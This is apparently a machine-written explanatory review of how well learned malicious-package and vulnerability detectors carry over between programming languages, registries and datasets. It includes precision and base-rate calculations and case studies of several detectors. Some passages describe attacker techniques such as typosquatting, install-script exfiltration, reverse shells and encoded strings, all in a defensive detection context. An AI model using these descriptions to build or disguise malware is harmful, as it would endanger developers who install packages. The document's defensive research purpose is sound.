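# Do learned detectors of malicious code work across programming languages and frameworks?

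## What is a learned detector of malicious code, and what would it mean for one to carry over?

A learned detector of malicious code is a model that uses training examples or a prompt, not only hand-written rules, to label programs as harmful or harmless. Malicious code is code that someone wrote to do harm, such as stealing passwords or opening a backdoor. Most published detectors scan public package registries, where programmers download reusable code, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

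Registries attract attackers because almost anyone can publish there and installation is automatic. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, explain that when npm installs a package, it also fetches the package's dependencies and runs their installation scripts with the user's full privileges. In one attack, someone altered event-stream, a package with 2 million weekly downloads, so that it stole Bitcoin wallet keys. Human reviewers cannot keep up with the number of new package versions, which Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, put at around 100,000 a week.

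Developers train a detector on the code they have, which usually comes from one or two languages and a few years. The detector carries over if it still catches malicious code from other languages, frameworks or years without overwhelming its users with false alarms.

### Malicious code and vulnerable code

The IADC Lexicon's *Malicious Code* entry, which draws on US government standards, defines malicious code by its purpose, as code "intended to perform an unauthorized function or process" that damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A vulnerability is a flaw, usually accidental, that an attacker could exploit. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid the CVE Program's members to list general-purpose malicious code there. OpenSSF's *Malicious Packages*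 (2024), an open database of harmful packages, excludes vulnerability reports.

Sejfia and Schäfer describe a mild example of malicious code. In August 2019 someone published an npm package named mogodb, one letter short of the popular mongodb. When installed, it ran a short script that sent the computer's network name to a remote server. The stolen information was worth little, but the code did what its author intended. A C program has a vulnerability if it copies a user's name into a fixed space in memory with the function strcpy, which never checks the length. A long enough name spills into neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The programmer meant no harm, and the repair can be as small as replacing strcpy with strncpy, which accepts a length limit. *Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) gives this swap as typical of how little vulnerable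 code differs from safe code.

Much of the evidence on whether detectors carry over concerns vulnerabilities, because researchers have far more labelled examples of them than of malicious code. When a project fixes a catalogued flaw, the code from before and after the fix stays public, and each version becomes a sample. Safdar and colleagues collected 236,663 C and C++ functions this way, about half of them vulnerable. *MulVuln* (2025) uses 4,466 CVE entries with 30,987 patches in seven languages.

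Malicious packages are much scarcer, because registries delete them on discovery and attackers repeatedly publish the same code. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) started with 2,071 malicious JavaScript packages and 273 Python ones. After old versions, copies from the same campaign and other duplicates were removed, 102 JavaScript and 92 Python packages remained. Guo, Liu and colleagues later built a collection of 6,420 malicious npm versions, but checking the labels took about 287 hours of expert time.

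The analogy between the two kinds of code is weak in two ways. First, Guo, Liu and colleagues point out that harmful and harmless packages call the same system functions. The call that runs a build script can also open a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands. Malicious code may therefore contain no flaw, and judging it requires some idea of what the program is meant to do. Second, a malicious author may disguise the code to avoid detection, which doesn't happen with accidental bugs. So far this has mattered less on npm than one might expect, since 80.3% of the malicious versions in that collection used no evasion technique. But npm doesn't require a scan before publication, so those attackers had little reason to use one.

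If detectors fail to carry over on accidental vulnerabilities, that seems a decent warning about malicious code, but success would be weaker reassurance. The two categories overlap when someone disguises a backdoor as an ordinary bug, which matters for code review. The CVE rules allow members to list products that someone has modified in this way.

### Four kinds of detector

The oldest and cheapest kind is a classifier that represents each program as a list of numbers, called features. Sejfia and Schäfer's system, Amalfi, uses eleven features, including whether a package opens network connections, whether it runs a script on installation and how long ago its previous version appeared. Its best classifier is a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to classify a package. Ladisa and colleagues chose 141 features that are not specific to any one language. To spot disguised text,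 for instance, they replace every character with a letter for its type: lowercase, uppercase, digit or symbol. The string YmFzaA==, an encoded form of the word "bash", becomes ULULLUSS, while the plain word "while" becomes LLLLL. They then compute the entropy, which measures how varied the result is. This works the same way in any language. *MalGuard* (2025) defends this kind of detector on cost, since running a large model over all of PyPI is expensive. The drawback is that the detector can use only the features its builders thought to include.

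Developers fine-tune a language model, a network that has already learned from a large body of text or code, by training it further on labelled examples. *MOLOT System Card* (Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at the security company Positive Technologies that uses BERT, a small and fairly old language model. Other software first maps which functions call which, then writes the calls out as a sequence of activities, such as reading a file or starting a process. BERT labels the sequence for each file without processing the source code itself. If any file is labelled malicious, the whole package is too. Such descriptions of behaviour could in principle suit any language, but someone with security expertise in each new language still has to write the software that extracts them.

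Prompted large language models need no training on detection. The user gives the model some code and an instruction to judge it, as *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) did with 13 models. Results depend heavily on the instruction. SocketAI questions the model over three rounds and tells it to challenge its own earlier conclusions. When Guo, Liu and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI with GPT-4.1 mini, it caught only 44% of the malicious npm package versions. They attribute this to the model abandoning correct verdicts when told to challenge them, as well as to cautious scoring and a limit of 20 files per package. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, so the figure describes that set-up and not what current models can do.

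The fourth kind gives the model retrieved examples of known malware to compare against. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, built IntelGuard from 8,024 web pages by security firms, of which 4,420 contained analyses of malicious code. IntelGuard cuts a package into slices around sensitive calls, retrieves similar malicious snippets with the experts' explanations, and prompts a language model to judge whether the behaviour fits the package's stated purpose. In the npm comparison, IntelGuard caught 94% of malicious versions and SocketAI caught 44%, both using GPT-4.1 mini. Several of the people who ran that comparison also built IntelGuard.

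Other results on retrieval are mixed. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), rechecking the alarms from two rule-based tools with retrieved patterns raised the share that were correct from 35% to 81%. *Detecting Malicious Source Code in PyPI Packages with LLMs* (Ibiyo, Louangdy and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval gave only mediocre accuracy. One of its sources was a set of security advisories with no entries on Python malware, which suggests that the benefit depends on retrieving relevant precedents. If so, a store filled from npm and PyPI may help little with a package in another language.

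### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of harmful samples that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless samples that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either is low. The base rate is the share of harmful samples among everything scanned.

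Precision follows from three of the others:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that 1 package in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 packages, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are correct, so the precision is about 8%.

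That base rate is realistic. Sejfia and Schäfer scanned 96,287 package versions from one week and found 95 new malicious ones, about 1 in 1,000. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because they could count only the ones they caught. The formula also reproduces the 8.05% precision that Guo, Liu and colleagues report for a tool named EMPHunter. They mixed one malicious package with 111 harmless ones and inspected the tool's ten most suspicious candidates. Recall was 80.46% and the FPR was 8.28%.

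Research datasets rarely contain so little malicious code. The npm comparison used a collection in which 47% of samples were malicious, and Ladisa and colleagues trained on data that was 10% malicious. On a test set that was half malicious, the detector in the worked case would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 94%. When 1 in 1,000 samples is malicious, its F1 is 15%, although the detector and the kinds of code it scans are the same. Recall and FPR do not depend on the mix, so they are safer to compare between studies.

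Lopatkin and colleagues encountered this problem when they deployed MOLOT. Its package-level precision was above 92% on their validation data, where more than half of the packages were malicious. They then ran it for two months on the 2,672 packages that developers at their company submitted. It flagged 9.24% of them, roughly 247 packages, and experts found every flagged package harmless. Amalfi had a much lower false-alarm rate. On the last day of its trial, after daily retraining, its decision tree and supporting checks produced 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones from 17,063 versions.

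### The shifts a detector can meet

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is used on. Six such shifts matter here.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The programming language, or its version | Python to Java, or Python 2 to Python 3 |
| Framework | The ready-made structure or library that the code builds on | One web framework to another |
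| Project | The codebase, with its own purpose and conventions | A video player to an operating system |
| Style | The naming, layout and phrasing of code that does the same job | Short variable names to long ones |
| Author | The person, group or AI model that wrote the code | One attacker's packages to another's |
| Time | The period in which the code appeared | Packages from 2021 to packages from 2023 |

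Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, treats a change of codebase as a combined change in project content, coding conventions and library use. *CodeS* (2022) separates changes of programmer from changes over time by holding the task fixed, and adds shifts in how often particular words and grammatical structures appear in the code.

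In real code, several shifts usually occur together, and separating their effects takes a deliberately designed experiment. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), which concerns predicting whether code is correct, uses the same programming problems in Python, C++ and Java. It also puts each problem in either the training set or the test set, so that a model tested on a problem in Java has not been trained on the same problem in Python. Malicious packages don't allow such a controlled comparison, because Python and JavaScript malware differ in their attackers and installation mechanisms as well as their language. A drop in score between the Python and JavaScript package registries therefore need not come from the language.

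An output monitor checks what an AI model produces, in this case code, before anyone uses it. The monitor has to check code in many languages because the model writes in whatever language a user's project needs. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say it is critical for such models to handle the many less common languages.

### Zero-shot transfer and joint training

Researchers use "cross-language" for two different experiments. In zero-shot transfer, they train a detector on one language and test it on another that was absent from its detection training data. In joint training, they train one detector on several languages and test it on those same languages. Zero-shot transfer tests how a detector performs on a new language, while joint training tests only whether one model can replace several.

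Ladisa and colleagues trained their "cross-language" classifier jointly, on pooled JavaScript and Python samples. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) uses "cross-language" to mean zero-shot transfer of a vulnerability detector, for example from C++ to Java. Even specialists confuse the two meanings. Lopatkin and colleagues cite Ladisa and colleagues as having shown that transfer between npm and PyPI is feasible, although pooled training cannot show that. In Lopatkin and colleagues' own study, MOLOT's F1 on JavaScript packages was 0.966 after joint training but 0.488 after training on Python alone.

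"Zero-shot" is also ambiguous. For a prompted model, it often means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. Even in the stricter sense, the underlying model's general pretraining has usually included plenty of the target language. Wu and colleagues note that such transfer often works surprisingly well between human languages but has mixed results between programming languages. A detector with a good zero-shot score on Java may therefore not do as well on a rare language that was barely present in pretraining.

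A transfer score also needs to be compared with a same-language baseline. In *Verify Before You Fix*, detectors trained and tested on the same language reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.91. The best zero-shot result, from C++ to Java, was 0.78, so changing the language lowered F1 by at least 0.10 even in the most favourable case.

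## Does a detector of malicious packages work in another language's registry?

A detector of malicious packages works only partly in another language's registry. A detector trained only on npm or only on PyPI does much worse on the other registry, where it misses much of the malware, flags a large share of the harmless packages, or sometimes both. A detector trained on packages from both does about as well on each as one trained on that registry alone. In one 2026 test, a large language model given hints from PyPI did well on npm, although the malware may already have been in its training data.

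### Joint training on surface features

Distinct malicious samples were scarce, so Ladisa and colleagues looked for signs that attacks in both languages share, such as installation scripts, disguised strings and web addresses. A detector that relied only on these signs could learn from both languages at once.

In their conference slides, Ladisa and colleagues sort the 141 features into six groups. One feature records whether the package runs a script on installation. Others measure the size of the code in words and lines. A third group counts sensitive strings, which include web addresses, IP addresses and suspicious terms from hackers' cheat sheets, along with encoded versions of those terms. Entropy measures are used to detect disguised text. Another group measures the density of plus signs, equals signs and square brackets, which programmers use to assemble strings. The largest group,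 with 91 features, counts the files in the package by extension. No feature names a Python or JavaScript function, so nobody has to maintain a list of dangerous functions for each language.

The malicious samples came from Backstabber's Knife Collection, a public archive of harmful packages. The team removed copies in three steps.

| Samples remaining | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Full archive | 2,071 | 273 |
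| Latest version of each package only | 1,505 | 225 |
| One package per labelled campaign | 1,408 | 133 |
| One package per set of identical feature values | 102 | 92 |

The campaign labels identified few of the duplicates in the JavaScript archive. The team found the rest by comparing feature values, and by that measure 95% of the archive was duplicates. For harmless samples, the team took popular projects from 150 subject categories, nine for each malicious package. Popular projects are unlikely to contain malware, but they differ from much of what people upload to a registry.

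The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Because there were so few samples, the team set none aside for a final test and used cross-validation instead. They split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, until each part had served as the test set once. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. The last column below is not in the paper but follows from the precision, the recall and the 10% share of malicious samples.

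| Tested on | Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | JavaScript | 96.5% | 75.5% | 84.4% | 0.3% |
| JavaScript | Both | 97.1% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 0.2% |
| Python | Python | 74.4% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 2.4% |
| Python | Both | 87.1% | 55.6% | 66.9% | 0.9% |

In both languages, joint training reduced false alarms but caused the classifier to miss more malware. Recall varied by 7 to 14 points between runs, so these differences are only suggestive.

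### Ten days on the live registries

From 24 October to 2 November 2022, Ladisa and colleagues ran the XGBoost models on 31,292 newly uploaded packages and checked the flagged packages by hand. They found 58 malicious packages that nobody had reported, 38 on npm and 20 on PyPI.

| Registry | Trained on | Passed as harmless | False alarms | Correct alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 10,428 | 1,229 | 38 | 11,695 |
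| npm | Both | 10,519 | 1,083 | 37 | 11,639 |
| PyPI | Python | 19,097 | 485 | 15 | 19,597 |
| PyPI | Both | 19,196 | 385 | 17 | 19,598 |

The two npm rows should have the same total, but the joint model's row is 56 packages short, with no explanation. This matters little, because even if all 56 were false alarms, the joint model would have raised 90 fewer false alarms than the JavaScript model.

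The precision matters more. On npm, 37 of the joint model's 1,120 alarms were correct, which is 3.3%, compared with 97.1% in cross-validation. (The paper prints 3.4%, apparently from dividing correct alarms by false ones.) Some of this fall was bound to happen, because malicious packages made up 10% of the training data and only about 0.3% of the live npm packages. Rearranging the precision formula shows how much:

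FPR = recall × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

In cross-validation this gives an FPR of 0.635 × (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.029 / 0.971), or about 0.2%. At that rate, the roughly 11,600 harmless npm packages would have produced about 24 false alarms alongside the 37 correct ones, and precision would have been about 60%. They actually produced 1,083 false alarms, an FPR of 9.3%. The 0.2% is rough because it comes from about two false alarms among 918 harmless packages, but even an FPR of 0.5% would have left precision near 40%.

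So the lower base rate explains the fall from 97% to about 60%, and the rest of the fall must have another cause. Most likely, harmless packages on the live registry looked unlike the popular projects in the training data. Most of the false alarms were tiny packages that did almost nothing, which people upload to reserve a name or to try out the publishing process; one contained only its creator's CV. Because the classifier's only harmless training examples were popular projects, a nearly empty package probably resembled malware more closely, since malware also tends to be small and undocumented. Only 25% of the malicious npm packages contained a Markdown file, the usual format for a readme, compared with 82% of the packages that passed.

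The false positive rate (FPR) was much steadier on PyPI than on npm. The Python model's FPR was about 2.4% in cross-validation and 2.5% on the live registry, so the base rate of malicious packages alone explains why its precision fell to 3%. The joint model's FPR roughly doubled, from 0.9% to 2.0%. On npm, the FPR of both models rose more than thirtyfold, even though the features and the method of choosing harmless samples were the same for both registries. An FPR measured on popular packages may therefore be close to the live rate in one registry and far below it in another.

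Ladisa and colleagues prefer the joint model because it saved reviewers work. Compared with the single-language models, it raised 146 fewer false alarms on npm and 100 fewer on PyPI, while finding one fewer malicious package on npm and two more on PyPI. They suggest that data from each language helped the model find clues that were hard to detect in the other's data. The joint model used both the features that mattered most in the JavaScript model, installation scripts and missing Markdown files, and the one that mattered most in the Python model, code size.

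The scan could not measure recall, because nobody checked the packages that the models had not flagged. But the team learned from news reports that 12 other malicious packages had been uploaded to PyPI in the same period, and every model had missed all 12. Each was a copy of a legitimate package with one malicious line added. With these included, the joint model caught at most 17 of 32 malicious PyPI packages, or 53%. Features that summarise a whole package are poorly suited to detecting this kind of attack, since one added line barely changes them.

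### Cerebro and behaviour sequences

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, tested a detector called Cerebro on zero-shot transfer as well as joint training. Cerebro describes what a package does in plain English, on the theory that theft looks much the same in any programming language. In their examples, a Python package sends the user's name, computer name and current folder to a remote server, and a JavaScript package sends details of the computer's platform and processor. The two share almost no code, but both read information about the machine and then make a network call.

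Cerebro looks for 16 kinds of activity, grouped into reading information, transmitting data, encoding, and running a payload. It parses each file into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure, and searches the tree for these activities. It then works out which functions call which and lists the activities in the order they would run. Code that runs on installation comes first, then code that runs when another program imports the package, then everything else. The result is a text such as "import network module, use URL, use network module call", which a fine-tuned language model labels as malicious or harmless.

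Zhang and colleagues tested three language models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and the text encoder of T5. Their data comprised 2,675 malicious and 7,391 harmless packages. The table gives each model's precision, then its recall. The last column gives RoBERTa's approximate FPR, again calculated from the published figures and the mix of malicious and harmless packages.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 | FPR (RoBERTa) |
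|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | npm | 98.2% / 91.8% | 98.5% / 92.9% | 98.9% / 91.0% | 0.5% |
| PyPI | npm | 41.9% / 93.0% | 46.5% / 92.7% | 37.5% / 90.9% | 38% |
| Both | npm | 98.7% / 93.0% | 98.9% / 93.9% | 98.9% / 92.0% | 0.4% |
| PyPI | PyPI | 95.8% / 89.4% | 96.0% / 91.7% | 93.4% / 70.9% | 1.4% |
| npm | PyPI | 72.0% / 49.1% | 75.1% / 44.1% | 65.2% / 63.4% | 5.4% |
| Both | PyPI | 95.0% / 92.0% | 96.1% / 90.9% | 94.6% / 69.6% | 1.4% |

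Transfer failed differently in each direction. After training on PyPI, the RoBERTa version still caught 92.7% of npm malware, but its FPR rose from about 0.5% to about 38%. Its precision was as high as 46.5% only because 26% of the npm test packages were malicious. If 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, only about 1 alarm in 400 would be correct, compared with about 1 in 6 for the version trained on npm. After training on npm, the detector missed more than half of PyPI malware, and its FPR rose about fourfold.

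The most natural explanation is that PyPI malware was more varied. Among the new malicious packages that Zhang and colleagues later found, 95% of those on npm ran their harmful code on installation, compared with 70% of those on PyPI, and a larger share on npm stole information. A detector trained on npm would learn this narrow profile and miss PyPI malware that doesn't fit it. A detector trained on PyPI would learn a broader profile that covers npm malware but also many harmless npm packages. The harmless npm packages also had more files than the harmless PyPI ones, 214 on average compared with 75, so activities that also occur in malware may be more common in them. These explanations have not been tested directly.

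A detector's threshold may also be part of the problem. These models score each package and flag those above the threshold, and a new registry can push all the scores up or down. If that happens, resetting the threshold using a small labelled sample from the new registry might recover some of the lost performance without retraining. Precision and recall at one threshold aren't enough to tell whether that would work.

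Cerebro's plain-English descriptions helped it transfer between registries. When Zhang and colleagues fed in the activities without converting them to these descriptions, recall fell by 33 points on average across registries, but by about 1 point within a registry. When they replaced the language model with a decision tree, cross-registry recall fell by 61 points. Removing the order of the activities lowered recall by about 4 points and slightly improved precision. The transfer seems to come mostly from the language model's prior knowledge of words such as "network" and "encoding". A decision tree using the features of Amalfi, the npm detector by Sejfia and Schäfer, caught 4.7% of npm malware after training on PyPI.

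Joint training solved the transfer problem, and its practical benefit is having one model to maintain instead of two. Compared with training on the test registry alone, it raised Cerebro's precision by an average of only 0.3 points and its recall by 0.7. Zhang and colleagues also used their own data to retrain the detector by Ladisa's team. Adding the other registry's data to the training set raised that detector's recall on npm from 35.4% to 39.5% but lowered it on PyPI from 61.5% to 60.2%.

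Cerebro's false positive rate also held up better in use. Between March and October 2023, the BERT version scanned 923,638 new package versions, and reviewers confirmed 683 malicious ones on PyPI and 799 on npm. Only about 18% of its PyPI alarms and 36% of its npm alarms were correct. The rarity of malware is enough to explain this low precision, since the false positive rate was about 0.5% on PyPI and 0.4% on npm, no worse than in the laboratory. If nearly empty packages caused the false alarms that Ladisa and colleagues found on npm, that would explain the contrast with Cerebro, because such packages give it almost no suspicious activities to list.

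### The direction of the loss depends on the data

Two experiments of nearly the same design as Cerebro's are evidence against a conclusion its results might suggest, that a detector can learn to recognise npm malware from PyPI malware but not the reverse. *Malicious Package Detection in NPM and PyPI* (2023), an earlier version of the Cerebro paper, used less data. Lopatkin and colleagues built MOLOT on the same idea in 2026, but labelled single files, left out file names, and kept some of the values passed to each function. All three experiments used BERT. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1.

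| Experiment | PyPI to npm | npm to PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebro, early version | 90.0% / 82.9% / 86% | 61.6% / 40.0% / 49% |
| Cerebro, revised version | 41.9% / 93.0% / 58% | 72.0% / 49.1% / 58% |
| MOLOT | 93.2% / 33.1% / 49% | 76.1% / 86.5% / 81% |

In the early version, transfer from PyPI to npm looked close to a success, with a false positive rate of about 4%, but in the revised version the rate was about 46%. The main documented change was in the data. The revised version used 887 malicious PyPI packages instead of 517, with many of the new ones coming from a different archive, and added 574 harmless npm packages. Detectors' scores within their own registries changed far less. Whatever caused the difference, a single transfer score of this kind is not very reliable.

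MOLOT found the opposite pattern. The detector trained on Python gave few false alarms on npm but missed two-thirds of the malware, while the one trained on JavaScript caught most Python malware. Lopatkin and colleagues attribute this to their JavaScript data covering kinds of malicious behaviour that were rare in their Python data, rather than to the languages themselves. Their explanation also fits the revised Cerebro results, if the important factor is variety in the training malware. In both cases, the detector trained on more varied malware had higher recall in the other registry. It also had a high FPR there. Judging by the stated make-up of MOLOT's validation data, the JavaScript model flagged roughly a third of harmless Python packages.

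The early Cerebro result fits less well, since it combined high recall with few false alarms. None of these experiments kept the number and variety of malicious samples equal in both registries, as a proper test would. Their results on joint training are consistent, however. Compared with training on the test language alone, joint training lowered MOLOT's F1 by only 0.001 on JavaScript and 0.011 on Python.

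### Copies from the same campaign

Zhang and colleagues took 1,788 malicious npm packages from Backstabber's Knife Collection, an archive in which Ladisa and colleagues found only 102 distinct JavaScript samples. Zhang's group do not describe removing packages from the same campaign, and they split the data into training and test sets at random, so near-identical copies of the same attack probably ended up in both sets.

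Copies of the same attack would inflate the scores within a registry the most. If a detector has trained on nine copies of an attack, catching the tenth is weak evidence that it can catch new malware. One of Cerebro's results is consistent with this. With only 10% of the training data, the RoBERTa version still reached an F1 of 0.944 on npm, against 0.785 on PyPI. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lower diversity of npm malware, and copies are an extreme form of low diversity. File names may also have helped. Cerebro's text includes them, and Lopatkin and colleagues found that their rebuilt version relied on them as a shortcut.

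Copies of the same malware are less likely to appear in both the training and test data when the two come from different registries, because most campaigns stay in one registry. But Ladisa and colleagues found a campaign that put the same malicious behaviour in both npm and PyPI. Also, if copies from a few campaigns make up most of the npm test samples, a recall of 92.7% may mostly reflect whether the detector recognises those campaigns.

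The gap between 0.5% and 38% false alarms on npm is more reliable evidence, because it concerns harmless packages. The fall in recall from 91.7% to 44.1% on PyPI may be partly an artefact, if duplicate malicious packages raised the first figure. PyPI has such duplicates too: *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports only 2,283 distinct snippets of harmful code from 8,543 malicious PyPI packages. MOLOT's developers removed duplicates and mention packages that differed only by version, but removing only those would have left most of the copies in the JavaScript archive.

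### Newer tests and other languages

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports the best transfer result so far. Its detector, PyGuard, uses 304 behaviour patterns drawn from PyPI packages. A language model translates a package's sensitive operations into a list of actions, such as opening a connection and then redirecting keyboard input to it. If the list matches a pattern that occurred only in malware, PyGuard flags the package. If the patterns are inconclusive, the language model is shown similar past cases and classifies the code.

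The team applied the PyPI patterns unchanged to 1,762 npm packages, of which 809 were malicious. PyGuard caught 97.5% of the malware and raised 14 false alarms, a false positive rate of 1.5%. On the same packages, Cerebro caught 72.1% with 2 false alarms. Most of PyGuard's success probably came from the language model, because GPT-4.1 without any patterns caught 94.7% with 15 false alarms. The PyPI patterns added 23 detections, a small gain.

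Two features of the test made it easier than live use. First, GPT-4.1 may have seen some of the malicious packages, or reports about them, in training, because they came from the archive first described in 2020 and the model's training data runs to mid-2024. The team used newer packages to avoid this problem in one of its PyPI tests, but not in the npm test. Second, the harmless packages were chosen from the most downloaded, the same kind of choice that made false alarms look rare in Ladisa and colleagues' test. The archive also contains many copies, so the 809 malicious packages may represent fewer different attacks.

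Other recent detectors cover both registries but have not been tested for transfer between them. IntelGuard, for example, reached 99% accuracy in tests on 2,000 PyPI and 2,027 npm packages. But Guo, Song and colleagues filled its store of expert analyses from reports on both registries, so the tests did not include an unseen registry.

None of these studies tests a learned detector on packages in Ruby, Java or Rust, although several of the research teams expect their detectors to be simple to extend. Ladisa and colleagues say that their features suit any registry that supports installation scripts, and name Ruby and PHP as next steps. Zhang and colleagues say that a new registry needs only new software to extract the behaviour sequences. Lopatkin and colleagues go further and say that MOLOT could support a new language without retraining its classifier. Their own results make that doubtful,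 since the classifier trained on Python caught only a third of malicious JavaScript packages. JavaScript is close to the easiest case because, like Python, it is a scripting language whose packages can run code on installation, and the two languages' registries attract some of the same attackers.

Scarce data partly explains the gap. In October 2022, Backstabber's Knife Collection held 4 malicious Java packages, too few to measure a detector's performance. It also held 813 malicious Ruby packages, enough to attempt a transfer test, though nobody has reported how many would remain after removing duplicates.

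## Does a vulnerability detector work on a language it was not trained on?

How well a vulnerability detector works on a language it was not trained on depends heavily on the test. In the most favourable published test, detectors classified 77% to 80% of files correctly in a language they had not been trained to detect vulnerabilities in, compared with 90% to 92% in the language they had. In a less favourable test, detectors trained on a single language had average scores across six languages that were at most about 60% of those from a set of detectors, one trained on each language. Most studies of several languages train their detectors on every language they test, so they don't measure this difference.

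### One detector for seven languages

Shu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for multilingual vulnerability detection at dual granularities*, compared jointly trained detectors on C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. They took 20,165 functions from before and after repairs of catalogued vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2023. About half the functions were vulnerable and half harmless, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

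CodeT5P, a model pretrained on code, was the best of the smaller models, with 60.4% accuracy after fine-tuning. GPT-4o reached 72.0% when it was fine-tuned and given three similar labelled functions in each prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result doesn't show what current models can do.

GPT-4o and CodeT5P had almost identical F1 scores, 0.707 and 0.708, but CodeT5P flagged 75% of the harmless functions and GPT-4o flagged 23%. On data this balanced, a program that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.669, so an F1 of about 0.7 means little by itself.

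*MulVuln* uses the same functions and the same split. Most of its parameters belong to CodeT5, an earlier relative of CodeT5P, and all seven languages share them. MulVuln also learns a small block of extra parameters for each language. It compares each new function with a learned key for every block, then places the block with the best-matching key in front of the code before CodeT5 processes it, so users don't have to specify the language.

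This raised F1 from 0.694 to 0.722. With CodeT5P in place of CodeT5, the gain was only about 0.005. The table compares the three detectors by language. MulVuln's accuracy and FPR are not in the paper, but can be calculated from its precision, its recall and the make-up of the test set.

| Language | Functions | CodeT5P accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | MulVuln accuracy | MulVuln recall | MulVuln FPR |
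|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 5,468 | 70.6% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 96.7% | 51% |
| Python | 3,282 | 56.2% | 66.3% | 57.8% | 92.1% | 77% |
| Java | 3,235 | 60.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% | 96.9% | 81% |
| C | 3,056 | 50.8% | 75.6% | 55.4% | 100% | 90% |
| Go | 2,905 | 60.6% | 80.8% | 64.4% | 98.6% | 70% |
| C++ | 1,792 | 52.5% | 79.0% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 91% |
| C# | 427 | 61.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 95.5% | 64% |

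MulVuln caught every vulnerable C function in the test set but also flagged 137 of the 152 harmless ones. Its accuracy on C was only about 5 points better than guessing.

No language was hard for all three detectors. GPT-4o did best on Go and C++ and worst on Python and JavaScript, while the two smaller models did best on JavaScript and scored close to chance on C and C++. The C# figures come from 44 test functions, so GPT-4o's true accuracy on C# could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

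### What the random split does to these scores

Shu and colleagues split the functions at random within each language, not by project or date, so functions from one project can appear in both the training and test sets. They acknowledge this form of leakage. They removed only exact duplicates.

The random split may have helped GPT-4o in another way. Every vulnerable function is paired with its repaired version, which is nearly identical but has the opposite label. Unless the team kept these pairs together, which they don't mention doing, about 80% of the test functions had their counterpart in the training set. GPT-4o's three examples came from that set and were chosen for their textual similarity to the function being tested, so the counterpart would often have been among them.

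The scores of the models without fine-tuning fit this explanation. Adding examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 48% to 36% and DeepSeek-Coder's from 50% to 39%. A model can't score that far below 50% by guessing, but it could by copying the twin's label. The fine-tuned GPT-4o may have used the twin correctly, by inferring that a function very similar to a known vulnerable one is the repaired version. Its accuracy was 59% without examples and 72% with them. If the twins explain the difference, 59% is the better estimate for new code.

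This is an inference from the published scores, and one result may count against it. On functions from 2024 and 2025, the fine-tuned GPT-4o was right 55% of the time without examples and 79% with them. Shu and colleagues don't say where those examples came from, but if they came from the older training set, they can't have included twins.

GPT-4o also lost its lead on a second, more realistic test set of 1,019 vulnerable and 5,032 harmless functions. The extra harmless functions came from code that no security fix had touched. GPT-4o caught 41% of the vulnerable functions with a precision of 39%, for an F1 of 0.40. UniXcoder, another small model pretrained on code, reached an F1 of 0.46.

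### What pooling languages adds

Zhang, Le and Babar (2025), in *MVD*, compared one detector trained on six languages with six single-language detectors, a comparison Shu and colleagues did not make. They trained the joint detector, MVD, on Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C# and C/C++, treating C and C++ as one language. The single-language detectors were copies of an existing detector, LineVul. MVD and LineVul both start from CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code.

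The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision and recall at every possible threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that ranks functions at random scores about the share of functions that are vulnerable, here 0.05 to 0.21 depending on the language. The six LineVul models averaged 0.50 when each was tested only on its own language, and MVD scored about 7% higher. MVD scored 25% to 35% higher than LineVul on C/C++, Java and TypeScript, and was within 5% of it on the other three languages.

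The single-language models did much worse outside their own language. Their average scores over all six languages, calculated from MVD's reported lead over each model, were only about 0.2 to 0.3. Those averages include the language each model was trained on, so the scores on unfamiliar languages must have been lower still.

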